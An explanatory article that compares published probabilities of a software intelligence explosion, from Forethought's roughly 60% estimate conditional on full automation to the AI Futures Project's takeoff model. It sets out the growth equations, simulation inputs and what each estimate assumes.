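# Conditional and unconditional probabilities of a software intelligence explosion

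## What a probability of a software intelligence explosion refers to

A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without needing more computer chips. "Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more computing power: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated the probability of such an explosion at about 60%, assuming that AI systems already do all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, got an explosion in 49% of the random runs of an economic model. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a probability of around 20% to an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, as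 Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

These three probabilities, which lie between a fifth and three fifths, are for different events and rest on different assumptions, so one person could accept all of them without contradiction.

### The feedback loop

An AI company improves its software by paying people to have ideas, write code and run experiments. As AI systems take over that work, the company's research labour increasingly depends on how many copies of its AI its chips can run and how good each copy is. Better software improves both, so the same chips supply more research labour, which finds further improvements. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this loop in which a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. *Three Types of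 Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes the passage.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power for AI to do the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI could generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a task that would fill a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems, but it may well need more at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a case in which an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million copies do the work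 of a few thousand people.

AI systems already do part of the research and development that improves AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI could do 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it could do 26%. People still do much of the rest, and their number does not grow when the software improves.

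Chips could also have feedback loops, with AI designing better chips or robots building more chip factories. Researchers treat software separately mainly because its loop is faster. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and fine-tuning takes much less. Bringing a new chip technology into production and making a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Software research is also entirely digital and happens inside the AI companies, which makes it a likely candidate for early automation. Forethought also singles out software because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or restricting hardware, and an explosion on existing chips would bypass those controls.

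An intelligence explosion of any kind is at least as probable as a software intelligence explosion. If the software loop is too weak on its own, software and chips together might still be strong enough to cause one.

### The law of motion

Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on whether research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress peters out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers write them in 1.5 months, and if the pattern holds, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress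 speeds up only if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

The general form comes from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Write $S$ for the level of software and $R$ for research input, which in the simplest version is just labour. Then the growth rate of software is

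$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) captures duplicated effort, which economists call stepping on toes. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate, unless research input rises to compensate.

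While people do the research, $R$ depends on hiring. After full automation, AI systems do all of it, and on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice the labour. So $R$ is proportional to $S$. Putting that into the equation leaves a growth rate proportional to

$$S^{\lambda}\times S^{-\beta} = S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

which rises as software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and falls if it is smaller. The usual way to express this is as a ratio, the returns to research:

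$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $r$ is below one, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. If $r$ is exactly one, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If $r$ is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's fizzle has an $r$ of about 0.63, and its explosion has an $r$ of about 1.7.

$r$ can also be read as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which makes it possible to estimate $r$ before full automation. To see that the two readings agree, suppose human research effort and software have been growing at steady rates, $g_R$ and $g_S$. Software growth stays steady only if the increase in $R^{\lambda}$ exactly offsets the decrease in $S^{-\beta}$, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$ and therefore $g_S/g_R = \lambda/\beta = r$. Under steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current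 research, so this ratio is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research. For example, if a field's cumulative research doubles every year while its software doubles twice a year, $r$ is 2.

How quickly progress speeds up depends on its initial pace and on the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so $r$ alone does not determine it. Chan and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, which are averages from three areas of AI research, and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. (A $\lambda$ above one is odd for a quantity meant to capture duplicated effort; Ord and Tadepalli both cap it at one.) If $r$ were 1.01 and $\lambda$ were 1, progress would still accelerate, but software would have to double 101 times before the pace of progress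 doubled once.

Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle, because replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would give progress an initial speed-up before any feedback had happened. Forethought works through a case where software is doubling every month when full automation arrives and $r$ is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about thirty times better in a bit under a year.

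The equation has no term for the computing power that experiments need, for data, or for the months a training run takes. It also assumes that better software yields proportionally more labour. That assumption is fairly safe when the improvement consists of running the same AI more efficiently, but less so when the AI gets smarter. Chan and colleagues concede that proportionality is "potentially questionable" in that case. Tadepalli objects more strongly, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students is equal to one leading AI researcher.

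Taken literally, an $r$ that stays above one also implies that software becomes infinitely advanced on a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that $r$ falls below one as software nears some physical limit, possibly after an enormous amount of progress. Values of $r$ are not always comparable between papers, because Ord uses the letter for $1+\lambda-\beta$ rather than the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. The threshold is still one, but when $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's figure is 1.5.

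### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming something else is true. An unconditional probability is the probability without such an assumption, though it usually includes a date.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a storm tomorrow. In a storm, the ferry company cancels the morning sailing 80% of the time, and in calm weather 5% of the time. The conditional probability of a cancellation, given a storm, is 80%. The unconditional probability is

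$$0.30\times0.80 + 0.70\times0.05 = 0.275$$

or 27.5%. A passenger who hears "80%" from one clerk and "27.5%" from another has not found two clerks who disagree.

Davidson and Houlden's 60% is conditional on full automation. Forecasting an explosion by a given year also requires the probability that full automation arrives early enough for the explosion to happen by then, and the probability of an explosion without full automation. The second probability need not be negligible, since explosions occur in Tadepalli's model even though AI never automates every research task.

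### Five things to ask of an estimate

To interpret a published probability of a software intelligence explosion, a reader needs to know which event it describes, what the author assumes and holds fixed, how long the event has to occur, and whether the number is a degree of belief or the share of simulations in which the event occurs.

Of these, the event is the easiest to overlook, because sources use the same word for it but define it differently. For Chan and colleagues, an explosion compresses years of advances into months or less. For Tadepalli, it is a growth rate that keeps rising while human labour and chips stay constant. Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert by a certain date. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold, calling the choice "ultimately fairly arbitrary".

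Authors state the assumption of full automation more openly than their other assumptions. For example, Davidson and colleagues give a probability of about 50% that the software loop is strong enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. That estimate sets aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen, and they say that the all-things-considered figure is lower.

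Full automation may really happen, so a probability conditional on it can be multiplied by the probability that it happens. Hardly anyone expects the supply of chips to stop growing on the day of full automation, as Forethought acknowledges. Forethought holds the supply fixed to find out whether software progress alone could produce an intelligence explosion, so there is no sensible probability of a fixed supply to multiply by. It also matters which use of chips an estimate covers, because companies use them to train models, run experiments and run AI workers. Tadepalli's model covers only the last of these, so the 49% estimate does not account for a possible shortage of computing power for experiments.

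"Before 2029" is a calendar deadline, while "within a year of full automation" is a period that could begin in 2027 or in 2050. Tadepalli's condition sets neither a deadline nor a duration. A run counts as an explosion if growth keeps accelerating as the technology improves without limit, whether the first noticeable effect takes months or decades.

Finally, the two figures are different kinds of number. Erdil's 20% is a degree of belief; Erdil speaks of how much "credence" the evidence can support. Tadepalli's 49% is the share of 200,000 simulation runs in which the conditions for an explosion held. Each run drew six uncertain inputs at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this share "is not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). It depends on the ranges chosen, and it leaves out any doubt about the equations, which are the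 same in every run. Someone who thinks the model omits a serious bottleneck should put the probability below 49%, and someone who thinks it omits a strong source of progress should put it above.

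## Forethought's estimate: after full automation, with compute held fixed

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Houlden give a 60% probability that, after full automation, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, in one year or less. They give about 20% to at least ten years of progress in one year. Both figures are shares of simulations, rounded to one digit, which Davidson and Houlden adopt as their rough degrees of belief.

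### The conditions

The simulation starts when a company first uses AI that can do all of its research, which Forethought calls ASARA. That could mean one slightly better AI for each researcher or a million far better ones, so Davidson and Houlden define it as 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each with the same ability as the researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold. The 900-fold figure is a compromise. If labour rose only tenfold, the explosion would start slowly, and growth in compute, which the simulation leaves out, would speed it up a lot. If labour rose 100,000-fold, much of the explosion would have happened before the simulation began.

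The estimate has three more conditions. The company's compute for AI research stays constant from then on. Nobody pauses the work to understand what is happening, make sure the AI is safe or assess legal risk. And each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

The estimate assumes constant compute, which makes it too low as a forecast, and no pauses, which makes it too high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give some idea of how much chips matter. They put the probability of accelerating progress at 50% from software alone, 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots build the chips too.

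### The evidence that Eth and Davidson collected

Daniel Eth and Davidson had made the underlying argument in March 2025, in the Forethought report with the toy example of AI researchers writing papers. To estimate $r$, the returns to research, they compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. The best data came from the research group Epoch AI, which found an $r$ of about 1.4 for image recognition (90% range 0.8 to 2.4). Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, where AI learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A cruder estimate for algorithms in general is an $r$ of around 4, since the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates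 grew by about 7%.

These figures mostly measure efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that fine-tuning and similar techniques might double $r$, and that gains in capability might double it again, so their best guess for the present was between 1 and 4. They reduced this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments. On that basis, they considered an explosion "at least decently likely" if people did nothing to prevent it. They did not estimate how much progress it would bring, which was the purpose of the August simulation.

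### How the simulation works

The simulation uses the law of motion from the economics of growth, but research input now combines labour $L$ with compute for experiments $C$:

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ (alpha) is the importance of labour relative to compute. In this form, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, though with diminishing returns. Sceptics dispute that it can. Since $C$ is constant and $L$ rises in proportion to software, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of software therefore takes $2^{\beta-\alpha\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

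Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is $p=\alpha\lambda$, the number of times the pace of progress doubles if research labour suddenly doubles. The other is $r=\alpha\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research with the reduction for fixed compute built in. If $T_i$ is the length of one doubling, the next one takes

$$T_{i+1}=T_i\times2^{\,p(1/r_i-1)}$$

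The exponent is negative when $r$ is above one, so the doublings get shorter.

In the simulation $r$ drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on the same chips:

$$r_{i+1}=r_i-\frac{r_0}{D}$$

where $r_0$ is the starting value and $D$ is the number of doublings between full automation and the limit.

Each run draws the inputs at random and applies these two rules until software reaches its limit. The length of the first doubling is the recent doubling time divided by the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time at three months, which is partly a judgement. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six to include improvements made after training, then to three because they say software has doubled when the gain is as useful as running twice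 as many AI researchers.

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next is about 3% shorter. Acceleration stops when $r$, which starts at 1.2, falls to one, a sixth of the way to software's limits, counted in doublings. If $r$ starts at 2.4, the second doubling is 11% shorter than the first, and acceleration continues for nearly 60% of the way. If $r$ starts at 0.6, the second doubling is 15% longer than the first, and progress never accelerates.

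### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every distance between 6 and 16 years is equally likely. For the other inputs, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

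**Initial speed-up.** Labour rises 900-fold, but progress doesn't, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the same compute. Five AI researchers, asked how much faster AI progress would be overall, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. That means software progress about 10 times faster if software accounts for half of the total. When they estimated the sources of speed-up one by one, the answers implied 28 times. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, suggested that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress 40% more slowly, from which its authors derived a speed-up of 21. The simulation's own equation, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.6, gives

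$$30^{0.3}\times30^{0.5}\approx2.8\times5.5\approx15$$

where the first factor is for having 30 times as many researchers and the second for their thinking 30 times as fast.

All of these are above the median of 8 that Davidson and Houlden chose. They went lower on purpose, because weaker AI will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. (*AI 2027* also has a figure of only 5, but for an AI that is superhuman at coding and may be less capable than ASARA.)

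**Returns to research.** The chain of adjustments starts from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. Two of them raise it:

- More efficient training can produce a smarter AI as well as a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. This takes $r$ to 2.8.
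- Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting improve an AI after its main training, and they can also make it think faster. This takes $r$ to about 4.

Three adjustments lower it:

- Researchers will no longer get more compute for experiments each year, so extra labour will achieve less. This takes $r$ down to about 3.
- Some algorithms only work at large scale, and growing compute let researchers pick the easy improvements at each new scale. OpenAI measured image recognition in a way that partly avoids this effect and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, against 9 in Epoch AI's data. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7.
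- Easy improvements will run out before full automation. If software is ten factors of ten from its limits, an $r$ of 1.7 loses 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. At one such improvement every two years, it loses about 0.5 by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments cancel out. The increases nearly triple $r$, and the reductions then cut it by 70%. The last reduction also makes the estimate depend on when full automation arrives. By the same arithmetic, full automation in 2028 would leave $r$ at nearly 1.4, unless software had improved unusually fast in the meantime. An explosion would therefore be more likely if full automation came early, as Eth and Davidson also thought.

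The reduction for scale may be too small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency could come from a handful of changes that pay off more at larger scale, and that better data may account for most software progress. (Epoch AI also thinks that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion used overly conservative estimates, so its criticism doesn't all point one way.)

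The adjustment for smarter AI matters most for whether $r$ ends up above one. As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate $r$ using only reductions in the compute needed to run AI. They get a range of 1 to 2, which they say suggests that an explosion is fairly likely even without gains in capability. But that check leaves out all three downward adjustments to $r$. If those apply here too, the range falls to roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion unless AI also gets smarter.

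Davidson later re-estimated the value of smarter AI using researchers' opinions about how much top experts outperform typical ones. This calculation implied that training an AI with ten times as much effective compute makes research only 2.2 times as fast, while the median inputs imply about four times. Davidson thought this gap was fairly big and might mean that the original adjustment was too generous. But the lower figure also implied that doubling the effective compute for training was worth less than running twice as many copies, which seemed wrong to Davidson.

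**Distance to the limits.** The human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ calculations over 30 years of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first ASARA takes $10^{28}$, so AI training would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. They allow for a factor anywhere from 100 to a million.

Human learning isn't optimal. The brain sees very little data for its size, and fixing that might improve learning efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Forethought also lists four smaller gains, such as better coordination between AI systems. Multiplying the low guesses gives $10^4$ and multiplying the high ones gives $10^{14}$. Forethought cut the high figure to $10^{10}$ because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

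The total distance is therefore 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Such gains would be unprecedented. In Epoch AI's data, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch AI reports no gain much larger than that over any period.

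**Parallel labour.** The median of 0.3 for $p$ is the product of 0.6 for $\lambda$ and 0.5 for $\alpha$. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence about $\lambda$.

### The results

| Version of the simulation | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
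| With a gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The years in the table are years of total AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute. Once compute stops growing, all progress has to come from software, so three years of total progress takes six years' worth of software progress. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025.

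These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. If $r$ were exactly one in every run, software would keep whatever pace full automation gave it. Three years of progress in one year would then need a speed-up of at least 6, which 60% of the draws reach. Ten years would need a speed-up of 20, which 17% reach (ignoring the limits of software). These shares are almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%, because the feedback loop speeds up some runs and slows down others, and over a full year the effects nearly cancel.

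Over four months, the feedback loop makes a big difference. At a constant pace, only 21% of the draws would produce three years of progress in that time, compared with 41% in the simulation. Ten years of progress in four months would require a constant speed-up of 60, well outside the sampled range, but 12% of runs achieve that much progress because they accelerate.

The 60% therefore depends on the speed-up as well as on $r$. If the range for the speed-up were just as wide but centred on 15, the value from the simulation's equation, 83% of the draws would reach 6.

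Ten years in one year is less likely partly because the limits get in the way. About 58% of the draws start with $r$ above one, and 60% put the limits more than ten years away, so 35% satisfy both. A reader who reran the simulation with $r$ constant until software hit its limit got 33%. Letting $r$ fall along the way brings this down to 18%. (The 58% is very close to the 57% for three years in one year, but they are different events, since a fizzle can be fast and an acceleration can start from too low a pace.)

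### Retraining and a gradual start

If software doubles every few days but training a new AI takes three months, training will hold progress back. A company could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain cuts training time to a third and leaves a tenfold gain for building a better AI. In the retraining version, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This requires one extra doubling of software each time, so if the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it doubles after six.

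This barely changes the results. The ten-year figures rise slightly, perhaps because the same rule makes progress slow more gently when $r$ is below one. Small differences may also be noise, since the main version gave 56% and 17% when Davidson and Houlden compared it with the variants.

But the retraining version has no minimum training time. Ord argues that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI is crucial, and that growth faster than exponential would probably end once that time couldn't get any shorter. If training always took three months, a company could produce four generations in a year. To make three years of progress in that year, each generation would have to contribute nine months' worth. That may be possible, especially since fine-tuning can improve an AI between training runs. Three years of progress in four months would have to come from little more than one generation,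 so the 41% estimate depends much more on training getting shorter.

The gradual version starts before full automation. AI first speeds up software progress by 10%, and the boost grows over five years to its full size, between 2 and 32 times. Compute keeps growing during those five years and then stops. Because the simulation starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median $r$ to 1.7 and put the limits 9 to 19 years away. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17% to 32%. The new inputs cause this increase. According to Davidson, a gradual start with the old inputs makes the explosion slower.

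### How far to trust the numbers

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and they would take at most one significant figure seriously. They are more confident that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Without such an approach, thirty years of progress in one year would need a $10^{30}$-fold improvement in software, far beyond even their most generous limit.

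Some readers thought even this was too confident. One objected that the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed, citing its guess that a better learning algorithm than the brain's would be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The reader saw no reason to rule out 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the number. Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating the inputs from several angles. He agreed, however, that this guess was "especially ungrounded" and that it was fair to want a much wider range for the limits, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. The guesses came from asking people with relevant expertise and having others review the answers.

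Allowing more room for software improvement mainly raises the chance of the most extreme outcomes. Another reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so the high guesses for software might not be so extreme. Davidson reran the simulation with up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement available beyond the human brain, instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points. Davidson considered 16 too high but reasonable.

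The model could also be too optimistic. In it, $r$ falls steadily until software reaches its limit, so if $r$ starts high, it stays above one until software is most of the way to that limit. Davidson thinks $r$ could easily drop below one much sooner, even if it starts at 4.

"Software" in the model includes training data, and much recent progress came from using text that people had already put on the internet. More AI researchers can't find another source of text that large. Davidson counts this among the model's biggest weaknesses, but thinks that AI systems could write training material aimed at the skills they most lack. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI systems already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers, but it is unclear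 how well this works in other fields.

In October 2026, Forethought's website still gave about 60% and about 20%. Newer evidence on $r$ gives little reason to change them. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Davidson and Eth, use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the average parameters imply an $r$ of about 1.4. These estimates don't include the reductions for fixed compute, so they should be compared with the 1.4 that Davidson and Houlden started from rather than their final 1.2. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above one. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but give no probability.

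## The AI Futures Project's estimate: time from automated coding to superintelligence

Forethought's 60% applies to a company that has already automated all of its research and gets no more chips. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, measures from an earlier milestone and assumes the supply of chips keeps growing. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 30% probability that superintelligence arrives within a year of the first AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and 60% within three years. In the simulations behind these estimates, which use Lifland's inputs, superintelligence arrives within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%.

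All of these figures include progress toward superintelligence that comes from adding more chips, so none of them is the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The closest equivalent in the model is a feedback loop driven by better research judgement alone, which occurs in 38% of the simulations.

### The milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
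| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research and development, with judgement about experiments as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

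Lifland's one-year and three-year periods start at the Automated Coder, when people may still be deciding which experiments to run, so they must cover the automation of the rest of research as well as everything that follows it. Forethought's simulation leaves out the time needed for that automation. It also starts with far more labour than the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires, which is only enough to match the output of the company's best researchers.

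An Automated Coder is an AI that can match the company's human coders, working without AI, while using 5% of the company's computing power. By the time AI can do the last few coding tasks needed to meet this standard, it will probably be far faster than people at most of the others. In the model's median case, AI is already making coders 32 times as fast when the milestone is reached.

The definition of superintelligence is harder to connect to the simulation, which tracks AI's ability to do AI research. The project describes its method of converting this into ability at everything else as very rough.

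### From coding to research taste

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI systems become unreliable at it. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the trend in this "time horizon" to estimate when it will reach the length that the project guesses an Automated Coder would need. It adjusts the trend for a possible slowdown in investment and chip production, and for the help AI already gives researchers. It also lets each doubling of the horizon come more easily than the last, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

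In the second stage AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company build experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The model multiplies the two. If $T$ is taste and $X$ is the rate at which the company can run experiments, software $S$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,T\,X\,S^{-\beta}$$

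where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ again captures ideas getting harder to find. $X$ depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Extra coders eventually stop helping much because the experiments have to wait for chips, but nobody knows how soon that happens: the model's 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the ordinary speed.

The length of this stage also depends on how good the AI's taste is when it masters coding and how quickly that taste improves afterwards. The company's average taste rises slowly at first, while the AI is better than only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

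The third stage begins with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when human researchers no longer add anything. In some runs superintelligence follows within months, while in others the feedback dies out and superintelligence arrives only once there are more chips.

### The taste-only singularity

Suppose that AI has fully automated research, and that from then on nothing improves except its taste. The company gets no extra coding labour and no extra compute. If each doubling of research speed still takes less time than the one before, the model has what the project calls a taste-only singularity. (Research speed here means how many times faster software research goes with AI than it would with people alone.)

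Three quantities decide whether this happens:

- how much more valuable a top researcher's choice of experiment is than a median researcher's
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The first two combine into one number, $m$, which is how many times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. With chips fixed, effective compute grows only through software, so taste is proportional to $S^m$ and the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. The singularity occurs if $m$ is greater than $\beta$.

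To see how fast the doublings get shorter or longer, note that software has to double $1/m$ times for taste, and therefore research speed, to double once. Over that stretch the growth rate of software changes by a factor of $2^{(m-\beta)/m}$. The next doubling of research speed therefore takes

$$b = 2^{\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the last.

Lifland's median inputs are 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$. With these values, software has to become about 16 times better for taste to double, and by then further improvements are about 2.4 times as hard to find. Because research is only twice as productive, $b$ is 1.2, meaning each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the last. The median case therefore has no singularity.

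The inputs are uncertain enough that 38% of the simulations have one anyway. In 17%, $b$ is below 0.7, which makes the feedback at least as strong as in the project's model for *AI 2027*. The formula can't produce a $b$ below 0.5, but even if $b$ stayed at 0.5, research speed would in theory become infinite after twice the length of the first doubling. The 38% and 17% figures leave out the ultimate limits of intelligence, which slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference before superintelligence.

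The older model predicted a faster takeoff mainly because it assumed that research taste would improve faster. The AI Futures Project had roughly estimated the strength of the feedback from its own guess about how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. For the new model, it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures, and concluded that taste would improve more slowly.

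That evidence is better but indirect, because it uses stand-ins for taste. The model also has to extend the pattern well beyond any human. It assumes that researchers at the 99.9th percentile choose experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and that another step of the same size multiplies the value by 3.7 again. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is about three times as far from the median as the best human, so its experiments would be roughly $3.7^3$, or 50, times as valuable as the median researcher's. Experiments that good may not exist. The estimated time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly taste improves, so errors in this part of the model could change it substantially.

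The project nevertheless prefers taste to Forethought's unit, the number of AI researchers working in parallel. It expects better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because a company with limited compute for experiments gains less and less from additional labour.

### Lifland's probabilities and the reasons for them

| | Share of simulations | Lifland's belief |
|---|---|---|
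| Taste-only singularity | 38% | no figure |
| Superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

The shares in the middle column show that a singularity and fast progress don't always occur together. If all three shares count the same runs, at least 12% of runs have a singularity but take more than a year to reach superintelligence, because 38% have a singularity and only 26% reach superintelligence within a year. At least 5% reach it within three years without a singularity.

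As a made-up example, suppose research speed has to double four times between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. If the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 20% longer, all four take less than eleven months, even though the feedback is fizzling throughout. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is 5% shorter, there is a singularity, but the four doublings take almost four years.

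The mismatch has other causes in the actual model. A run can take more than a year to get from automated coding to automated research, and the taste-only feedback has its full effect only after that. But a run can also reach superintelligence when taste alone would not get it there, because the company keeps adding chips and better automated coding still helps a little. According to the project, growth in compute also makes the outcomes less "binary" than in its older model, with fewer very fast or very slow runs.

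Lifland's probabilities are higher than the shares of simulations for two main reasons. First, AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, which the model leaves out. Automating these would take longer to have an effect than automating software research, but Lifland thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. Second, a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

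The adjustment for chips and the economy mostly affects the three-year figure. Lifland thinks these factors make superintelligence within three years more likely even without a taste-only singularity. Much of the increase from 43% to 60% therefore doesn't come from AI improving software, and that part shouldn't count toward the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

Lifland also expects the model to contain mistakes, and thinks that on average they make its takeoff too fast, but the reasons to expect a takeoff faster than the model's seemed stronger. However, Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

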